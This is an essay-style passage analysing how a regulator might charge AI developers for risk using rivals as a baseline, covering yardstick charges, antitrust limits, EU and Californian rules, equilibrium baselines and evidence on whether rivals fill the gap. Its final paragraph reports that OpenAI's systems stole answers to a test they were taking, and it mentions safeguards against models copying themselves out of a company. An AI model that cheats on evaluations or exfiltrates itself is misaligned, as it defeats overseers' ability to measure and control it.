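Shared risks are normally a reason to judge companies against their rivals. If the price of fuel rises for every water company, their average cost rises too, so no company is penalised for an increase it couldn't control. With AI, the shared part of the risk may be the most dangerous part. If someone discovers a way around the safeguards that all developers use, every developer becomes more dangerous, but none is charged more. The same happens if they all rely on a test that fails to detect a dangerous capability.

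The regulator's promise would also be hard to keep. A water regulator can let one of many companies fail and find another operator. But a government that considers a leading AI developer important to its economy or security would be under great pressure to reduce a ruinous bill, and the developer would know this.

### Antitrust limits on what developers can tell each other

Developers would need figures for their rivals' risk to predict what they owed, but competitors can't freely exchange such information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists sharing competitively sensitive information as a type of cooperation that may raise concerns under US antitrust law. Courts usually judge exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, but they normally treat agreements to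 restrict output as illegal without examining the effects.

An agreement to pause development when a model fails a safety test could fall into the stricter category. Felstead considers a variant in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. He thinks this might still count as a coordinated restriction, although the auditor's independence would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, complying with it would not violate antitrust law.

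A charge set by law has the same advantage. As in Sweden, each company could report its figures to an agency, which would calculate the averages. But when there are few companies, an average can reveal their individual figures. With two developers, each one's baseline is its rival's risk level. With three, a developer that knows one rival's figure can work out the other's. The agency could publish less, but developers would then find it harder to check their bills or plan for future ones.

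### Rivals in European and Californian law

The EU AI Act uses other developers' models to decide which models need the strictest oversight. A general-purpose model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition compares capabilities and doesn't depend on how the law classifies the other models, so it isn't circular. If two developers have equally advanced models, both are covered, whereas Meta's "uniquely enable" test, read literally, could excuse each model because the other exists.

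The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities shifts as the most advanced models improve. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may no longer match the best in 2027, even though it is just as dangerous. The Act limits this problem with a fixed threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the European Commission can change that number. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining results from a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

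The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the Code, shows how a developer might adopt this exemption.

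The open model doesn't need to be safe or to have passed any assessment. Like Google DeepMind's similar rule, the exemption is reasonable for measures against theft. But it covers the whole commitment, which also includes measures against sabotage by employees and against models copying themselves out of the company. A better open model doesn't make those events harmless, so one careless release could remove several unrelated protections from every weaker model.

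The commitment on safety measures, such as filters and refusals, contains no similar exemption, but the Code's general standard for methods does depend on other developers. Developers must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever developers accept as best at the time. This encourages developers to adopt each other's improvements, but a handful of them could keep the standard low by accepting very little as best practice.

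California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) takes a different approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the type of general-purpose model on which AI products are built. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, ruled out only the largest and most expensive models as sources, so a smaller rival model could have counted. SB 53 stops developers from using each other's models as the baseline for information, though chatbots still influence what people publish elsewhere.

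### References that end in an absolute assessment

A regulator can also break the circle by letting a rival serve as a reference only if it has passed an assessment that doesn't refer to anyone else. Suppose a model is acceptable if its risk is at most 4, or if it is no more dangerous than another acceptable model. Two models with a risk of 7 can then each qualify by comparison with the other, so the rule is consistent with accepting both or rejecting both. If the reference must have passed the assessment at 4, neither model qualifies, and rejecting both is the only consistent outcome.

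The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers these risks, has a rule close to this. A developer can skip some work, including evaluations by independent outsiders, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur, and it must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, within a negligible margin. The reference model must meet these conditions:

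- It has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. Alternatively, it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for those where it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
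- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition excludes most competitors' models, because companies rarely give rivals their parameters. It also deals with the difficulty of judging a rival's safeguards from outside. The clause seems mainly useful within one company. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the rules, gives the example of three Anthropic models trained at the same time. Showing that the most capable one is safe could reduce the work for the others. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

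However, the chain of references doesn't always end in an absolute assessment. A model from before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without a full assessment. For later models, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though they must justify them and include a safety margin. The AI Office must receive the report but doesn't have to approve it. The Code also suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market as part of the risk analysis, and it doesn't expressly prevent a developer from judging a risk acceptable partly because rivals already create it. Even a full assessment could therefore rely partly on a comparison with rivals.

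Risk creep could also return if each new model became the reference for the next. The Code requires a full assessment of every newer reference model, which should keep the chain of references short, but it's unclear whether a model that used the exemptions counts as fully assessed. The regulator could avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the original one.

Even a strict limit on which rivals count can leave more than one stable outcome. The two developers in the earlier example have their own standard of 2 but match their riskiest rival. If only rivals at 4 or below count, an outsider at 7 no longer affects them. But an outsider at 4 still draws both up to 4, and they stay there after it reforms, because each can point to the other. Any common level from 2 to 4 is stable. Comparing each new model with a specific earlier one avoids this problem, since nobody can change the earlier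 model's assessment by behaving differently now.

A regulator could apply the same principle to a charge by counting every rival above the limit as if it were at the limit. The table compares this with an ordinary yardstick, using a rate of 1 and a limit of 4.

| Developers' risk | Payments with rivals' ordinary average | Baselines with the limit | Payments with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 8 | −4.5, 0 and 4.5 | 4, 3 and 3 | −2, 2 and 5 |
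| 12, 15 and 18 | −4.5, 0 and 4.5 | 4, 4 and 4 | 8, 11 and 14 |

The ordinary payments cancel out in both rows, but with the limit the total rises from 5 to 33. Rivals can make a developer's baseline stricter than 4 by showing that more safety is possible, but they can never make it laxer than 4. This is the soundest use of rivals' conduct in a baseline, although developers below the limit would still lose money by helping each other. The regulator must also be able to set the absolute limit and measure every developer's risk in the same units.

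### Who could calculate such a baseline in late 2026?

The EU's AI Office is the regulator best placed to build this baseline. Developers that follow the Code must give it their safety frameworks and a report on each model, all unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The reports include the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from external evaluators. The Office can ask for more samples. It must protect confidential information, so it could compare developers without passing their figures to competitors.

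But the reports don't contain the numbers a regulator needs to set a yardstick. Developers may express a risk as a probability, a range or a word such as "moderate", and each can define its own risk levels. A regulator can't average one company's "moderate" with another's 2%. Sweden's charge works because every plant reports kilograms measured by the same methods. The AI Office would first have to require common tests and a common scale.

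It would also need more staff. When the Code came out, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, recruit faster and pay more. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the fixed computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They praised the UK's AI Security Institute for attracting leading technical experts, but that institute has no regulation to enforce. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could provide closer access than written reports, but this doesn't give a regulator the right to see comparable evidence from all of their rivals.

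## Can the baseline be what would happen in equilibrium without the developer?

A yardstick uses rivals' actual conduct, which the developer's presence has already influenced. To measure the difference a developer makes, a regulator could instead model the industry without it, predict what the remaining developers would do, and charge the developer for the gap between the damage with it and the damage without it. This is a responding-rival baseline in which the regulator assumes that the remaining developers reach an equilibrium.

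The definition is not circular, even though the remaining developers would also pay charges that need baselines of their own. Those baselines come from still smaller industries, each with one developer fewer, down to a single developer whose baseline is no developers and no damage. The regulator can start with that case and work upwards, calculating each charge from cases it has already solved.

With six developers, the regulator would have to solve six games with one developer, 15 with two, 20 with three, 15 with four, six with five and one with all six. That makes 63 games, and ten developers would require 1,023. A computer could handle either number, but it would be hard to know how each group of companies would behave, because nearly all of these industries are hypothetical.

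### Four pairs of developers

In the earlier example of two developers with interchangeable systems, either system alone causes expected damage of 10 and the second adds nothing. Suppose a developer that holds back pays nothing, and one that proceeds pays 10 minus its baseline.

If proceeding is worth 3 to each developer, either one on its own would owe the full 10 and hold back. Each developer's baseline is therefore zero, because its rival would not proceed without it. Each owes 10 for proceeding whatever the other does, so neither proceeds. This rules out the outcome, possible under the fixed-rival baseline, in which both proceed and nobody pays. A developer can no longer use a rival's recklessness as its baseline if the rival would have held back on its own.

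| Value of proceeding | Baselines | Outcome | Payments | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | neither proceeds | none | 0 |
| 12 and 12 | 10 and 10 | both proceed | 0 and 0 | 10 |
| 12 and 3 | 0 and 10 | both proceed | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | neither proceeds | none | 0 |

In the second row, each developer would have proceeded alone, so each is fully replaceable and the regulator collects nothing for the damage of 10. Proceeding is still worthwhile overall, because the developers' gain of 24 exceeds the damage.

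In the third row, both developers do the same thing, but the first pays for all the risk because the second would have held back without the first. The second pays nothing because the first would have gone ahead anyway. A developer's bill therefore depends on how much its rival stands to gain, which the developer may not know.

In the last row, the two developers together would gain 12 and cause damage of 10, so society would be better off by 2 if they proceeded. But each would be charged 10 for a gain of 6, so that benefit is lost. The fixed-rival baseline always allowed the best outcome, along with worse ones. The new baseline rules out a bad outcome in the first row, but it also rules out the best one in the last.

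Two details of the rule matter more than they seem to:

- **Developers that hold back must pay nothing.** If the formula applied to everyone, a developer in the first row whose rival proceeded would owe 10 even if it held back. It would have no reason to hold back, and "both proceed" would be an equilibrium again.
- **Rivals must pay the charge in the imaginary industry too.** A lone developer that paid nothing would proceed for a gain of 3. Both baselines would then be 10, and both developers would proceed without paying.

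The second point also gives a sensible answer when a foreign developer is beyond the regulator's reach. The foreign developer pays no charge in any of the games, so it proceeds on its own, and the domestic developer's baseline is 10. The domestic developer therefore owes nothing. Under a gross charge, it would have to give up a gain of 3 without reducing the damage.

The calculation takes the regulator's rate as given, so it does not determine what the rate should be. In the last row, suppose the regulator charges only half of the damage. A lone developer would owe 5 for a gain of 6 and proceed. With two developers, each one's baseline would then be 10, so both would proceed without owing anything. At 70%, a lone developer would owe 7 and hold back, and two developers would both hold back too. Raising the rate from 50% to 70% cuts the damage from 10 to zero, although the regulator collects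 nothing at either rate.

### The Clarke pivot rule

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke published a rule for public projects that handles the last row better. It also compares the world with and without each participant, but assumes the remaining participants follow the plan that is best for everyone left, including the public.

Under the rule, the regulator asks each of the two developers what proceeding is worth to it. The regulator then chooses the plan with the largest total gain after subtracting damage, and charges each developer for the loss its presence causes everybody else.

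When proceeding is worth 6 to each developer, the best plan is for both to proceed, because their combined gain of 12 exceeds the public's loss of 10. Without the first developer, the best plan would be for the second to hold back, and the total for everyone else would be zero. With the first developer, the second gains 6 and the public loses 10, so the total for everyone else is −4. The first developer therefore pays 4, and by the same calculation so does the second. Each keeps 2, and the regulator collects 8, which is 2 less than the damage.

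When proceeding is worth 12 to the first developer and 3 to the second, the first pays 7 instead of 10. It gets credit for the 3 that the second gains, because the second would have had to hold back alone. The payments in the other two rows don't change.

A developer can't profit by lying on its own, because its report affects its bill only by changing the plan, but two developers can profit by lying together. If proceeding is really worth 3 to each but both report 12, the regulator will conclude that either one would have proceeded alone. It will let both proceed and charge neither, which brings back the outcome that the recursive definition removed. The rule also gives the regulator the power to decide who proceeds, and the regulator may collect too little to compensate the people harmed.

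### What would the others do?

Economists who study pollution treaties have a similar problem. To judge whether a treaty is stable, they need to know what a group of countries could achieve by leaving it, which depends on how the other countries would respond. Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reject two common assumptions about that response.

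One is that the outsiders would pollute as much as they could. In Karl-Göran Mäler's model of acid rain, which put no upper limit on emissions, this threat was severe enough to sustain any efficient agreement. Mäler concluded that the approach was useless because it ruled out too little. Chander and Tulkens add that outsiders who did this might be harming themselves.

The other assumption is that outsiders would carry on as before, as in a fixed-rival baseline. Chander and Tulkens question this because the outsiders' old conduct may no longer be best for them. They assume instead that each outsider does what is best for itself, which leads to an equilibrium between the group and the remaining countries.

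In their model, there is only one equilibrium when countries act separately. Suppose there were two, and total pollution was higher in the first. An extra unit of pollution would then harm each country at least as much in the first as in the second. Each country would therefore stop polluting at a point where another unit was worth at least as much to it as in the second, so it would pollute no more than it does in the second. Total pollution would then be no higher in the first, which contradicts the assumption.

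This argument fails for interchangeable AI systems. It holds only if an extra unit of pollution does at least as much harm when there is already a lot of pollution as when there is little, but the second of two interchangeable systems adds no harm.

Individual best replies are only one possible assumption. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander 2003) gives an example with three identical countries. Under a full agreement, each gets a payoff of 1/3. If one leaves and the other two keep cooperating, it gets 3/8, so leaving is profitable, and total pollution is 3/8. If the other two also stop cooperating, it gets zero and total pollution is 3/4. If AI developers had a safety agreement, a regulator using this baseline would also have to predict whether the others would keep cooperating without one of them.

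Chander argues that when one of three countries leaves an agreement, the other two would stop cooperating if they looked far enough ahead. They get 1/8 each by continuing without the third, but if they split up, all three have a reason to return to the full agreement, which is worth 1/3 to each. This is plausible if the countries can renegotiate easily. But the prediction depends on how far ahead they look, which is hard for anyone else to observe.

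The recursive charge most closely resembles the recursive core. In *A recursive core for partition function form games*, Kóczy (2007) assumes that when some players leave, the remaining players respond with the solution of the game that is left, found by the same method as the solution of the original game. His related paper, *The Core in Normal Form Games*, extends Chander and Tulkens' approach by letting the remaining players form groups of their own. Neither method needs a separate guess about how the remaining players will respond, but in both, the game that is left may have several solutions or none.

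### Guesses that come true

Another economic theory deals with small changes instead of departures. In a model of conjectural variations, each firm guesses how far its rival will move in response to a one-unit move of its own. According to the lecture note *How to Choose in theory*, Arthur Bowley's 1924 version includes perfect collusion and the main models of competition between two firms as special cases.

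Such a model can therefore produce very different outcomes, depending on what firms guess about each other's responses. The standard reference for narrowing down these guesses is Bresnahan's *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures* (1981). The economist Dixon loosely summarises its consistency condition as requiring that the responses firms expect from each other equal the responses they would actually make, given their expectations.

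The squared penalty from earlier, which charges each developer half the square of the gap between their risk levels, shows how this works. If each developer expects no response from the other, each in fact follows the other halfway, so the expectation is wrong. If each expects the other to follow halfway, it has less reason to close the gap itself, and it follows by only a third. In general, an expected response of v leads to an actual response of

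(1 − v) / (2 − v)

The two are equal when v is about 0.38. The cautious developer then takes about 5.7 units of risk and the bold one 8.3, compared with 6 and 8 when they expect no response. The total is 14 in both cases.

*How to Choose in theory* credits Bresnahan with showing that consistency leads to a unique outcome, but adds that game theorists dislike the model. Bresnahan later generalised his definition, and *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the general version. A regulator that required only consistent expectations could end up with any baseline.

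Even a correct guess about small changes may not predict what happens when a developer leaves. With the ordinary response to the squared penalty, the cautious developer would choose 2 if the bold one took no risk, because the penalty grows with the gap. But if the bold developer left the industry, the cautious one would choose 4, because there would be no gap to penalise. The bold developer therefore adds 12 of the 14 total units by the first comparison and 10 by the second. A charging rule would have to specify whether "without the developer" means that the developer exists but takes no risk, or that it doesn't exist.

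### When does a system with feedback have one answer?

The theory of causal models deals with such "what if" questions more generally. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that determines its value from the others. To find what would have happened had one variable been different, a researcher replaces its equation with the chosen value and solves the remaining equations. If influence runs in only one direction, there is exactly one answer.

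Halpern explains in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* that a causal model with feedback may have one solution, several or none, and that the solutions can represent equilibria. His logic distinguishes what is true in every solution from what is true in at least one. This distinction would be useful in a charging rule, because a developer might add damage compared with one equilibrium and none compared with another. But if there are no solutions, any statement about all of them counts as true. A rule that charged a developer whenever damage would be lower "in every equilibrium without it" would therefore apply even if no such equilibrium existed. The regulator should also have to show that at least one exists.

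Removing a developer can cause exactly this problem. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give an example of three variables that have a solution together but none after one of them is fixed at 1. The same structure could arise with three AI developers:

- The first takes one unit more risk than the second.
- The second would take one unit more than the first, but lowers its risk by one unit for every unit of effort that the third puts into shared safety tools.
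- The third's effort is the first developer's risk minus 3.

The only solution is risk levels of 5 and 4 and an effort of 2. Without the third developer, each of the other two wants to take one unit more risk than its rival, so their risk rises without reaching a solution, as before. The third developer makes the industry safer, but the regulator couldn't calculate its credit because the baseline doesn't exist.

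*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of "simple" models that don't have this problem. A model is simple if every subset of its variables has exactly one solution given the values of the rest. A simple model always gives a single answer to a counterfactual question, though the answer can be a probability distribution instead of one number. Fixing any of its variables produces another simple model.

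To apply this test, a regulator would have to check every group of developers, much as the recursive definition requires it to solve a game for every group. Two developers pass if each follows the other halfway, and fail if they copy each other. They also pass if each responds to every unit of the other's risk with two units of its own, even though every round would move them further from the solution. The test shows whether a counterfactual has one answer, but not whether real developers would reach it.

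A single answer may also be impossible to verify. In an example that the 2016 paper takes from the statistician Philip Dawid, researchers want to know how a particular untreated patient would have fared with treatment. The answer depends on how closely the outcomes with and without treatment are correlated. Even a perfect randomised trial can't reveal that correlation, because no patient experiences both outcomes. Similarly, even if a regulator knew how rivals usually respond when a developer leaves, it still might not know how these rivals would have responded this year.

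### Charging a range, or its upper end

Under the recursive charge, the two developers with interchangeable systems have one equilibrium because they lose nothing by holding back. Competition can change this. Suppose there are three such developers. Proceeding is again worth 3 to each, but a developer that holds back while a rival proceeds loses 9 because its customers leave.

To find the first developer's baseline, the regulator has to predict what the other two would do without it. Either of them alone would hold back, so in the two-developer game each owes 10 for proceeding. If one holds back, the other does too, because proceeding would lose it 7. But if one proceeds, the other loses 7 by proceeding and 9 by holding back, so it proceeds. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both proceed. The first developer's baseline is zero in the first and 10 in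 the second, so it owes either 10 or nothing for proceeding.

The regulator could publish the whole range. Kóczy recommends something similar in an earlier version of his paper on the recursive core. He treats an optimistic and a pessimistic solution as the two ends of an interval, which shows which outcomes are certainly included or excluded. A regulator could say with confidence that the developer owes between 0 and 10. But here that only means that the developer could be fully replaceable or not replaceable at all.

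Charging the upper end would give a definite bill. The regulator would always use the equilibrium with the least damage, in this case zero, and would have to do the same in every smaller game. Each of the three developers would then owe 10 for proceeding. If the regulator charged the lower end, all three would owe nothing and would proceed.

Even with a definite bill of 10 each, the three developers could still all hold back or all proceed. If they all proceed, they pay a total of 30 for damage of 10, and each is worse off than if all had held back. If the rate were 30% higher, each would owe 13 and lose 10 overall by proceeding. That is worse than losing its customers, so all three would hold back.

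The upper end also overcharges developers that really are replaceable. If the regulator counts any outcome it can imagine as an equilibrium, it will always find one in which the rivals hold back, and the charge becomes a gross charge. To keep some of the benefit of a counterfactual charge, the regulator has to limit the range to equilibria that its evidence supports.

(The word "pessimistic" can be misleading here. A regulator that is pessimistic about rivals expects them to proceed whatever happens, and this makes the developer's bill smaller. To be cautious about the danger, it has to be optimistic about what the rivals would have done.)

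### How developers could appear replaceable

Even with a single equilibrium, a small error in the regulator's estimate of what proceeding is worth to a rival can determine whether the developer owes the full damage or nothing. If proceeding is worth 9 to the rival, the rival would hold back without the developer, and the developer owes the full damage of 10. If it is worth 11, the rival would proceed anyway, and the developer owes nothing.

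A regulator that thought both values equally likely could use an average baseline of 5. This would avoid the jump, but the bill would be wrong whichever value was correct. A developer that gains 6 by proceeding would go ahead even if its rival would have held back.

Developers would have good reason to try to influence these estimates. When proceeding is worth 12 to one developer and 3 to the other, the first owes 10 only because the second would have held back alone. The first would pay almost 10 to convince the regulator that the second would have proceeded. The second would lose nothing by helping, because its own charge depends on how much the first wants to proceed and is already zero. If proceeding is worth 3 to each, both could announce that they would certainly proceed alone. If the regulator believed them, each announcement would remove the other's charge, and both could proceed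 for free.

A developer could also avoid the charge by splitting in two. A single company that gains 12 by proceeding owes 10. Suppose it splits into two subsidiaries that can both build the system, and either would earn the whole 12 if the other closed. Each would proceed without the other, so each has a baseline of 10 and neither pays anything. The regulator would have to treat companies with common owners as one developer, and watch for looser arrangements with the same effect.

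The most dangerous way for a developer to appear replaceable is to publish its methods or license its technology until a rival can take its place. An essay in Lawfare describes how easily knowledge already spreads. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Under an equilibrium baseline, such a publication could lower the publisher's charge, so developers could be rewarded for sharing dangerous techniques. A yardstick has a different problem, because it penalises developers for sharing safety techniques.

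### Do rivals fill the gap?

The size of the charge depends on whether another developer would soon do the same work if a careful one stopped. Many people in the industry seem to think so. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk giving ground to less cautious rivals. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where openly available models are catching up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the same concern among executives and researchers, who were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field.

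Anthropic, which defended its revised policy with the same argument, has also proposed a coordinated slowdown, according to a summary by Fudan University.

These are predictions, and some come from companies with an interest in them. A developer that wants to continue has a motive to believe that stopping would make no difference, and a charge based on replaceability would add a financial one.

Recent models provide some indirect evidence. Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that training the best model is enormously expensive, but training one that is just as good six months later is cheap, and give OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 as an example. The lead also changes hands quickly. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI seemed unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google took the lead, and that Anthropic was ahead by the following spring.

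This makes it likely that several companies could replace a leader eventually. But it doesn't show what they would do if the leader stopped, because in each case the leader was still there to compete with and learn from. Lawfare argues that when a leader accelerates, its rivals often catch up faster. If that is right, a leader stopping should slow the others down.

The charge should depend as much on when a rival would have released an equivalent system as on whether it would have. Suppose a system causes one unit of expected damage a month, and a rival releases an equivalent six months later. The developer adds 6 units by releasing first. If the rival learned from the developer's work and would otherwise have taken nine months, the developer adds 9. Treating the developer as fully replaceable because a rival followed would reduce its charge to zero, even though it exposed the world to the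 risk for at least six extra months.

A better test would be to see what rivals do when a developer holds back. No published study appears to have measured how rivals responded to OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 or to any release that a developer shelved that year. A researcher could compare rivals' release dates, computing budgets and safeguards with the plans they had before the pause.

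The results would be hard to interpret. Fortune reported that the July breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's systems stole answers to a test they were taking, caused widespread alarm inside and outside the labs. If rivals became more careful afterwards, they might have been responding to the breach rather than to OpenAI's pause. Two weeks is also much shorter than the six months Goldstein and Salib give for catching up. Rivals might leave such a short gap unfilled but still replace a developer that left for good.
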